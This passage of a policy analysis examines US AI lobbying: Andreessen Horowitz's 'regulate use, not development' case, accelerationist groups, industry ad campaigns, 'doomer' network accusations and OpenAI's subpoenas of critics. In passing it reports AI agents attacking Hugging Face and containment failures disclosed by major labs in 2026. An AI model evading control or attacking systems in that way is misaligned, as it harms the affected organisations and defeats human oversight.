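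Collin McCune runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported, citing current and former aides, that by February 2026 senior Republican congressional aides and top White House officials regularly called the firm before any other outsider when they considered moves affecting AI companies. The aides described McCune as their sounding board. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying helps explain this, since aides who already favour light regulation save time by calling someone who can quickly tell them how a proposal would affect AI companies. The aides' accounts are good evidence of access, but they don't show how often anyone followed McCune's advice.

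a16z had also expanded its lobbying, hiring Josh Arnold, a former executive at the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, as a registered lobbyist on AI, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Bruce Mehlman, one of the firm's outside lobbyists, met President Trump on 10 December 2025, a day before Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) also lists IBM and an association of technology chief executives among Mehlman's clients, so he may not have met Trump on a16z's behalf.

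Other people also bring McCune's arguments to Congress. At a House Judiciary hearing on state AI laws, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cited an essay by McCune on why policymakers fail builders. Thierer also quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful", which the firm later used in its proposal for Congress.

### Regulating uses and leaving development alone

The firm's best-known slogan is that government should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made the case as the firm's head of AI policy. He argued from four premises:

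- Lawmakers have traditionally regulated the uses of a technology. They punish people who commit crimes with computers or hammers, and they placed no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email.
- Existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already forbid most harmful conduct, with no exception for AI.
- Rules on how developers build models do not directly protect consumers, because a criminal who uses AI is liable either way.
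- Large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to such rules, and start-ups cannot.

Perault's history is selective. Federal regulators approve medicines and certify aircraft designs before anyone can sell them, because too many people would die if regulators waited for victims to sue. His comparison with internet protocols is also weak. A protocol is a published standard for exchanging data, while a frontier model can write code or plan an attack, and its developer decides how to train it.

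Safety groups reply that the slogan assumes there is always a user to blame. A hammer does nothing until someone swings it, but loss of control can happen without a malicious user, and there was none in the Hugging Face attack. Perault's argument works well for fraud and discrimination but hardly applies to an accident during development.

McCune and Perault think people misread the slogan, and they spent part of a16z's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* discussing the misunderstanding. The firm does accept some rules on development if Congress writes them. Its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* proposes that the federal government regulate the design, construction and performance of models, while states punish harmful uses within their borders.

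### The firm's proposal for a federal law

The firm set out its fullest proposal in December 2025 in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025). Its nine parts include penalties for harmful uses, protections for children, transparency about models and federal control over rules for development. They also cover worker training, research and a public institute that would give start-ups access to data and computing power.

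a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposed that a technical federal office could test AI systems for national security capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and "the ability to evade human control". This is the most important part of the roadmap for an office concerned with frontier risk. The firm treats loss of control as something government should measure, which NetChoice's statements do not.

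But the firm offered this as "one option", and did not say whether developers would have to submit their models or what would happen if a model failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants compulsory testing to come first. Responding to the American Leadership in AI Act, a separate package of bipartisan proposals, it said that Act I of a national framework "needs to be mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption".

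The transparency rules would be light. Developers of the more powerful base models would have to disclose:

- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

A developer could answer all of these without ever having tested whether its model can help make a bioweapon. The state frontier laws already require much more. The firm's list would help a customer choose a product, which was its stated purpose, but would give Congress almost no information about catastrophic risk.

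The firm also claimed that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because it helps attackers and defenders alike. That doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one weakness, while a hospital or water company has to find and repair every weakness, often with old equipment and few staff. In the same passage, the firm warned that AI could let many more groups carry out sophisticated attacks. Its practical recommendations are more persuasive. It wanted AI companies to be able to share information about misuse without breaking antitrust law, and banks to have more freedom to use AI in their defences.

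### Whether thresholds and licences protect incumbents

The firm opposes licensing on the grounds that it leads to regulatory capture. Ben Horowitz called parts of President Biden's AI order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). The argument depends on compliance costs being no lower for smaller companies and on dominant firms influencing whoever writes the rules. Opponents of California's SB 1047 added that a threshold can change, so a start-up that is exempt now might not stay exempt.

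Safety groups answer that frontier rules exempt small companies by design. The spending threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would have exempted almost every start-up, including those that build products on someone else's model. Zvi records that the group's 2024 bill, to guard against regulatory capture, would have barred senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after leaving office, and would have excluded anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from those posts. The bill would also have waived application fees for research and open-source projects.

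Yet Zvi, who supported much of that bill, shared part of the firm's worry that officials might use their discretion to lock out newcomers or refuse a permit to someone the government disliked. The capture argument is therefore much stronger against a discretionary licence than against a threshold that exempts small developers. The firm's own plan also requires a threshold, because it would exempt "less powerful models" from disclosure, but the firm does not explain how Congress should measure power.

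Trade associations representing Google, Meta and Amazon opposed the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which also counts against the simplest version of the argument, that such rules mainly protect incumbents. Anthropic, however, supports tougher rules and pledged $20 million to a rival super PAC, the Los Angeles Times reported. Its motive could be safety, commercial advantage or both.

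### Protecting open models

A company that releases an open model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Start-ups benefit because they can build a product without training a model from scratch or depending on a competitor. The venture capital firm a16z argues that whoever supplies these models will influence the technology's direction and norms. Its *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* warned that 80 percent of developers building with open-source tools were using Chinese ones. That figure excludes developers who build only on closed models, such as most versions of ChatGPT, so it does not mean that China supplies 80 percent of the AI that developers use.

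The firm also signed Nvidia's joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, alongside companies such as IBM and Hugging Face. The signatories wanted narrow legal remedies against people who unlawfully extract value from closed models, rather than sweeping restrictions on the techniques involved.

Safety groups object that nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. Users can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot watch for misuse or switch it off. Zvi titled one section of his review "Open Model Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". The firm responds by asking about marginal risk, the extra harm people could do with an open model compared with the tools they already have. This is a sensible test, and most models may add very little.

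The two sides mainly disagree about what to do while the risk is uncertain. The firm wants evidence of marginal risk before Congress restricts a release, while safety groups want developers to produce evidence about the risk before they publish the weights, because a release can't be undone. The safety groups have the better argument for the few models at the frontier, but the same delay would be hard to justify for the thousands of smaller ones.

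### The claim that models were no longer "black boxes"

In 2023 the venture capital firm a16z told two governments that AI developers had solved one of the main problems behind safety concerns, which is that nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, the firm responded to this "black box" objection by claiming that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It also argued that open source frees academics from the restrictions of proprietary platforms.

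The same claim appeared in a letter to President Biden that the firm published in November 2023. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. Neither document was addressed to Congress, but the signatures of well-known technical experts would have made the claim hard for a non-specialist to question.

Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later acknowledged that the claim was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

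The mistake may come from confusing access to a model with understanding it. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone inspect every number in them, but reading those numbers does not reveal why the model refused one request and answered another. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, look for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, then change those patterns to see how the output changes. They have explained parts of some models' behaviour this way, but they have not found a general method for reading a frontier model's reasoning.

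The problem remained unsolved in 2026. The firm's own December 2025 proposal for testing whether models can evade human control would be much less necessary if developers could read a model's intentions. On 24 August 2026, LawAI co-hosted an event on agent containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed in the preceding weeks (LawAI, 2026). Those failures are weaker evidence that the problem was unsolved, since a company could also fail to contain a system it understood.

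Outsiders cannot confirm that a model is harmless by examining its weights, so correcting the claim removes one reason to think open models are safe. The correction does not affect the arguments about competition, and it strengthens the argument about research, because academics need access to weights to study how models work.

### The race with China

According to Fortune (2025), McCune wrote in August 2025 that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with America's economic strength and national security. This argument holds only if regulation slows American developers considerably, China is close enough to benefit, and whoever leads in AI gains lasting power. McCune's firm focuses mostly on the last condition and offers much less evidence that an audit or a safety test would take long enough to change who is ahead.

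Some safety advocates accept that the race with China matters and propose other ways to stay ahead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode published after the 2026 election, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours considered it entirely possible that the Chinese government was stealing model weights from American companies. He thought both parties would support tighter export controls on chips and a requirement that companies improve security before training more powerful models. Theft would make faster development less valuable, since China would get the results anyway.

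The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that is not one of the safety groups, objects that treating AI as a zero-sum contest with China makes legitimate oversight look unpatriotic. This is a fair warning about rhetoric, but it does not help a congressional office estimate how much military or economic advantage a lead would bring.

The firm's arguments about China and open models are consistent only if leading means that the rest of the world builds on American technology, which publishing weights encourages. If leading means having capabilities that China lacks, publishing the most advanced weights gives up the lead. The firm usually argues for the first kind of leadership, but its national security warnings depend partly on the second. An office could reasonably support open release of ordinary models and still want frontier weights kept secure.

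### The Alliance for the Future

Accelerationists set up their own lobbying group in Washington, the Alliance for the Future, in early 2024. Its chair was Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who runs an AI start-up, and its first executive director was Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer. Its board included Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, the movement that made accelerationism an online cause. Neil Siefring, a former senior House staffer, joined as a fellow.

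In its founding manifesto, the Alliance for the Future promised to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". The group blamed decades of economic stagnation for the country's worst problems and expected AI to end that stagnation. It told conservatives that AI would eliminate "soulless corporate busywork" and that earlier technology had created the factory jobs they missed. It also compared AI to statistics and argued that an agency licensing AI would end up supervising every company that used it. That objection would apply to a law covering all AI, but not to one covering only models trained with very large amounts of computation.

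Some of the manifesto's evidence was poor. To show that government was imposing political bias on AI, it claimed that Google's Gemini paper cited Biden's order as a reason for its content policies. But the quoted passage only explains how Google chose outside groups with relevant expertise.

The Alliance for the Future, unlike NetChoice, responded to an argument about loss of control. It published a brief disputing that AI could improve itself almost without limit within weeks, arguing that research progress is continuous and brings slowly diminishing returns. If correct, this would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. But AI can escape control without one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to redesign themselves first.

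The libertarian magazine Reason criticized the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill in detail in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The article linked the bill to effective altruism but mostly attacked its text. It objected that the proposed agency's head could shut down the frontier industry for six months without the president's approval, and that an agency funded by its own fines and fees would have a reason to impose them. It also objected to a rule that made regulations easier to tighten than to loosen. Zvi similarly thought officials should be able to relax the bill's thresholds.

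The article exaggerated how many companies the bill would affect. It said the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons and that companies would need permits before developing software. The bill required permits only for its high-concern tier and gave weather forecasters a short form to fill out. An office that relied on the article would have learned about real dangers in the bill's emergency powers but been misled about who needed a permit.

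During the fight over the moratorium, the Alliance for the Future (2025) wrote to Senate leaders of both parties and to the senior members of the Commerce Committee. In the letter, Metzger said the measure would temporarily stop new AI-specific state laws from taking effect. This understated the moratorium's scope, which also included laws already in force.

After the Senate removed the moratorium, Alliance for the Future protested in *After Reconciliation* that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. The comparison supports a national standard, but it also supports licensing, because federal officials certify aircraft and license nuclear reactors before anyone may operate them. The group was founded to prevent that kind of prior approval for AI.

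Chau had left Alliance for the Future by early 2026, and the group had become milder. *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explained the group's support for the January letter that NetChoice also signed, and said the question was how to govern AI, not whether to. A later post on "human centered acceleration" still presented technological progress as one of the most powerful forces for improving human life, but another conceded that fears about dignity, jobs and human agency deserve to be taken seriously. By then the group's requests to Congress were hard to distinguish from those of the trade associations.

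### Philosophy and business

The accelerationist and commercial arguments lead to different conclusions when a bill exempts small companies. A well-designed exemption removes most of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint on behalf of Little Tech, but not the accelerationist objection that slowing the largest developers also deprives the world of cures and growth. Staff can ask advocates whether they would accept the bill with the exemption, and the answer should show which argument they are really making.

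The same people often make both arguments. Verdon also runs an AI hardware company, and the Alliance's manifesto quoted Andreessen on technology as "the glory of human ambition". a16z openly connected the two arguments when it called open-source AI "not just ideology, but business strategy" in its description of a podcast episode about how "doomerism" had captured the AI debate. The firm would profit if its companies grew quickly, and it would not bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. This financial interest does not make the argument wrong, and start-ups do need someone to explain their costs.

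### Build American AI's advertising and its message to conservatives

Build American AI brings the industry's case to voters as well as lawmakers. It is a 501(c)(4) offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, and its backers planned for it to run ads about the industry's legislative agenda while the super PAC concentrated on elections, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its executive director is Nathan Leamer, another former Targeted Victory executive. The group also sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, much as a cryptocurrency group had done before grading politicians on their support.

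In November 2025 the group began a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy. Besides advertising on television and online, it planned to organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches 10 million campaign pushing uniform national policy* (2025). That is about 19 calls per office if spread evenly across Congress. This could stand out on a subject few constituents raise, although staff would have to judge how many callers would have phoned without prompting.

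Leamer cited "broad public demand for congressional action" and for a uniform approach. Polls support the first claim better than the second. In one survey, more than 80 percent of likely voters wanted government guardrails on AI, and only 10 percent thought companies should innovate without restrictions. Voters who want guardrails may not want Congress to remove the ones states have already passed.

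The White House published its AI framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Many conservatives worried more about what chatbots might do to children. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported how Leamer tried to win them over. He said the framework was deliberately open-ended so that Congress could include changes that conservative activists had requested. He called child protections good policy and "also smart politics", because accelerationists could not otherwise get child-safety groups to accept preemption.

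Under this offer, child-safety groups would get federal protections and AI companies would get relief from state laws. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a socially conservative group, seemed willing to negotiate and said he wanted age checks on pornography sites and app stores, among other things. The trade does not address frontier risk, but it could eliminate the three state frontier laws if Congress accepted it and preempted state laws broadly. Leamer planned to support the offer with meetings, panels and a "digital army of activists" who would call and email lawmakers.

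### After the incidents of summer 2026

The containment failures of summer 2026 put pressure on advocates who had treated loss of control as speculation. The Trump administration had already begun to change its position. Bullock dates the shift to April, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newly announced Mythos model alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing security concerns about AI. The administration soon went further than many safety groups had asked. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons.

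David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March and now backed a new group opposing AI regulation, defended the order. "The ball is in Anthropic's court," he said the next day. In November, after Democrats won Congress, he warned that they would create a federal AI department whose approval frontier models would need. He predicted that the department would use this power to police misinformation and that the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

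The June order is a better example of what Sacks fears than anything in the Democrats' plans, because officials blocked a product without publishing their reasons. Sacks could argue that a single national security order differs from permanent review of every model. The Democrats' plans described in the same article cover independent safety tests, liability and emergency shutdowns, with no mention of misinformation. Republican Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill before the election that would let government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court.

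On 31 August, a week after the event on containment failures, Build American AI launched a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to defend the construction of data centres, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). This was the group's main announcement at the end of the summer. Voters had turned against data centres over issues such as electricity bills, so the group had an urgent political reason to choose that subject, whatever it thought of the containment failures.

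The election made the firm's closest relationships less useful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January 2027, the Republican aides who call McCune first will work for the minority, and the committee chairs who decide which AI bills advance will be Democrats.

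## The claim that safety advocates are an effective-altruist "doomer" network

Some opponents of frontier AI rules also attack the people who advocate them. The harshest critics say that a few rich donors from the effective altruism movement pay a network of "doomers" to frighten Congress into regulating AI. This account combines claims about money, coordination and motives with a claim that the danger isn't real, and some of these claims have much better support than others. Much of the evidence about money comes from a 2023 Politico investigation, in which the leading critics were academics, not companies, and were worried about AI's present harms.

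### Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellows

On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (Bordelon 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). The foundation paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022, and the first group of fellows cost nearly $3 million. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

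Many of the fellows worked in offices involved in drafting AI bills. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows went to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Commerce Committee aide said the fellow there had worked largely on a law about chips and research before the committee hired them full-time.

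The foundation gave far more to research organisations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a large think tank, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety, which organised that spring's public statement on extinction risk, received $5.2 million. Including the Horizon money, these grants total about $120 million, of which CSET received four-fifths.

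In April 2023 the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder established, a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. Alstott claimed he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal wasn't final. This is a weak explanation, since a draft can influence a bill once staffers have it. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, and Mitt Romney said testimony from him and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney helped introduce a bill on extreme AI risks the following year.

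Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which the foundation said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The foundation also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. RAND and CSET said donors had no control over their findings.

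Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the foundation's concerns "speculative science fiction". Both wanted more regulation of the systems companies were already selling, and feared effective altruists would help the companies avoid it. Later critics instead accused the movement of burdening those companies.

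TYT (2023), a left-wing online show, covered the story the same day, and the right-wing magazine The New American followed. Fortune (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" was too strong for the fellowships, because Bordelon had found some of the placements on Horizon's own website. A week after the investigation, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared in the capital and that most had links to effective altruism.

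### From foreign influence to "doomers"

In the 2000s, people on internet forums used "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. By 2023 the word had spread to arguments about AI, but Bordelon's article did not use it. Republicans in Congress have also attacked safety organisations without using it.

In late 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign groups had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. His main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). GovAI's staff had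 commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, and Cruz argued that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office". GovAI said it was aware of his request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

Cruz did not mention effective altruism in the published letter. He accused GovAI of focusing on "left-wing social policy" and cited its interest in unemployment and inequality. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained that the effective-altruist network neglected such problems. Representative Lance Gooden, another Texas Republican, requested a similar investigation in July 2026, but he suspected China. In the passages his office released, he did not name any effective-altruist group or call anyone a doomer.

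In September 2025, the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia said the bill tried to solve "a problem that does not exist" and called an earlier Biden administration rule on chip exports "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction". Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quotes both statements. According to The New York Times (2025), Nvidia also portrayed the GAIN AI Act as the work of AI doomers, which shocked Republicans who supported it. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, called it an "America First amendment".

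The label fitted the bill badly. Supporters talked about supplying American companies and keeping chips from China, and neither argument depends on believing that AI might escape control. Nvidia could fairly point out that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which does worry about catastrophe, was lobbying for the bill, but so was the conservative think tank American Compass. Gizmodo added to the confusion by describing ARI as a lobbying group for the AI industry.

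On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

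In November Sacks extended the charge to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed "propaganda money" from effective altruists for Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including who controls the news. To show that donors caused the gap, Sacks would have needed evidence that American opinion worsened as the donors' spending grew.

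### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected some of its critics of working for a competitor. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from the company at his home during dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. The company was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. Encode (2024) had filed a brief urging the court to block the change, which it believed would undermine OpenAI's commitment to public safety.

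OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode. According to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, OpenAI also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, the California frontier safety law that Encode was then supporting. Encode answered that it had no money from Musk and would not hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

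Field (2025) found in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston ran alone and which had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. According to Goldman, Johnston wrote on X that OpenAI had in practice demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner organisation his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. If he had complied, OpenAI, which lobbies Congress itself, would have learned which offices its critics were talking to.

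OpenAI denied trying to intimidate anyone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode's support for Musk's side and its incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". He also said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to serve subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them", The Decoder reported. Neither blamed effective altruism or used the word "doomer" in these statements.

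It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was paying a group that had supported his side in court, but its questions about state legislation are much harder to defend. It also asked another non-profit for its documents on SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even the questions about Musk's funding had little apparent relevance to the lawsuit, because the links were so speculative. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge also blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy the company. OpenAI had won its trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that victory did not establish that he had funded Encode.

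| Who made the claim | When | Supposed source of the influence | Used "doomer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon | October 2023 | Effective-altruist donors with ties to AI companies | No |
| Cruz | Late 2024 | European governments and non-profits | No |
| OpenAI | August to October 2025 | Musk or another competitor | No |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | Doomers and "pundits" | Yes |
| Sacks | October and November 2025 | Anthropic, then effective-altruist donors | Yes |
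| Gooden | July 2026 | China | No |

Each of these suspicions could be right about a different organisation, but groups directed separately by Europeans, Musk and Chinese interests would not form a single effective-altruist network.

### Shared money and coordination

The claim about shared funding is largely correct. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Roytburg reports that Weiss-Blatt put their combined spending at more than $1 billion and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor.

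That total covers research on the risk as well as efforts to reduce it, so it is far larger than any lobbying budget. The map also includes university laboratories and blogs that may never have contacted a congressional office. It is reasonable to include Bankman-Fried in a history of the movement, but he is very unlikely to have paid for a campaign in 2025.

Coordination is harder to establish. Raji called the network's members "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than civil rights groups. Several people at organisations with money from the foundation recommended licensing in 2023, including Alstott, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. But a foundation's grantees can recommend the same policy without instructions if it funds people who already agree with it. Licensing also had supporters outside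 the network, including Senator Josh Hawley, and some people with close ties to the movement opposed it. Anthropic had links to the foundation, but Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

Safety groups work together. They sign joint letters, as NetChoice and its allies do, and Encode runs monthly calls for its partners. This is ordinary coalition work, and the groups mostly announce it themselves. It doesn't show that they are centrally directed, and their public disagreements over whether to ask for audits or a ban suggest that they aren't. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism and is sympathetic to the movement, described it to Roytburg as "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suppose.

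The Center for AI Policy doesn't fully fit either side's account. In his 2025 fundraising appeal, Jason Green-Lowe said he had been an effective altruist for 15 years. His group lobbied Congress for years, wanted frontier AI to require permits and openly warned staff about loss of control, the movement's main fear, so it looked much like the organisation Sacks described. But Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, declined to fund it, and the group closed when its money ran out.

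But the same case partly supports Weiss-Blatt's description of the movement as "top down", because a few funders had enough power to decide whether Green-Lowe's group survived. If Green-Lowe was right that third parties had discouraged some funders from supporting it, the people who distribute this money talk to one another and sometimes reach the same decision. That is a form of coordination, though here it removed a lobbying group from Washington.

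### Fellows with money from technology companies

The ethical objection to Horizon is about its funding and applies whatever anyone believes about extinction. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts through a foundation that only seemed independent.

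Stretton's rule would apply to other programmes too. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also place technical fellows in Congress. In December 2023 Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the association. Venkatasubramanian said Horizon was following "the same playbook" as the network of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

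Politico examined both kinds of funding, but the political attacks were more one-sided. In the post that Roytburg describes, Sacks complained only about the donors. Yet a company-funded fellow has the more direct conflict of interest, because a bill could affect the company's profits within a year. Critics of Horizon could answer that effective altruists were paying for many more people. A source in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". The number of fellows matters if the offices writing the bills are filled with people who share a single viewpoint, but it doesn't justify exempting companies from the same rule.

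Zwetsloot said he hoped Congress would eventually hire enough permanent experts to make such fellowships unnecessary. Until then, an office could require each fellow to disclose who pays them, including the donor behind any intermediary. It could also bar fellows from working on bills in which their donor has an interest. Horizon did not tell Bordelon what share of its current money came from Open Philanthropy, so its fellows might have struggled to make a complete disclosure.

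### Hidden motives and the benefit to AI companies

Critics give two incompatible accounts of the donors' motives. Stretton said the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, while Sacks and Nvidia portray people with similar views as opponents of the industry.

The financial links behind Stretton's version are real. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Bordelon wrote, the foundation's senior officer for AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, and Matheny had just joined the trust that oversees the company. Moskovitz promised to return any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. Levine said the 2017 payment was a grant for safety research with no equity attached, and that Muehlhauser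 had no financial interest in Anthropic.

If these statements are accurate, personal enrichment is an unlikely motive. But people can favour a company that their friends and relatives run even if they make no money from it themselves, and a profit on Anthropic shares would give the foundation more to spend on its causes. A congressional office therefore had reason to learn about these links before taking advice on licensing.

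Open Philanthropy did not conceal its worry about catastrophic risks, and acknowledged it when Bordelon asked. Alstott's request to keep the licensing proposal and his authorship of it off the public internet is better evidence of concealment. It shows that one researcher wanted to lobby quietly, but not that his purpose differed from the one he gave the staffers.

A rule can help the labs even if the people who wrote it didn't intend that. Raji argued that only a few firms could cope with licensing, so it would strengthen existing monopolies. Levine replied that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on rich companies and give smaller ones an advantage. As with Andreessen Horowitz's similar argument, the answer depends largely on whether the rule exempts small developers.

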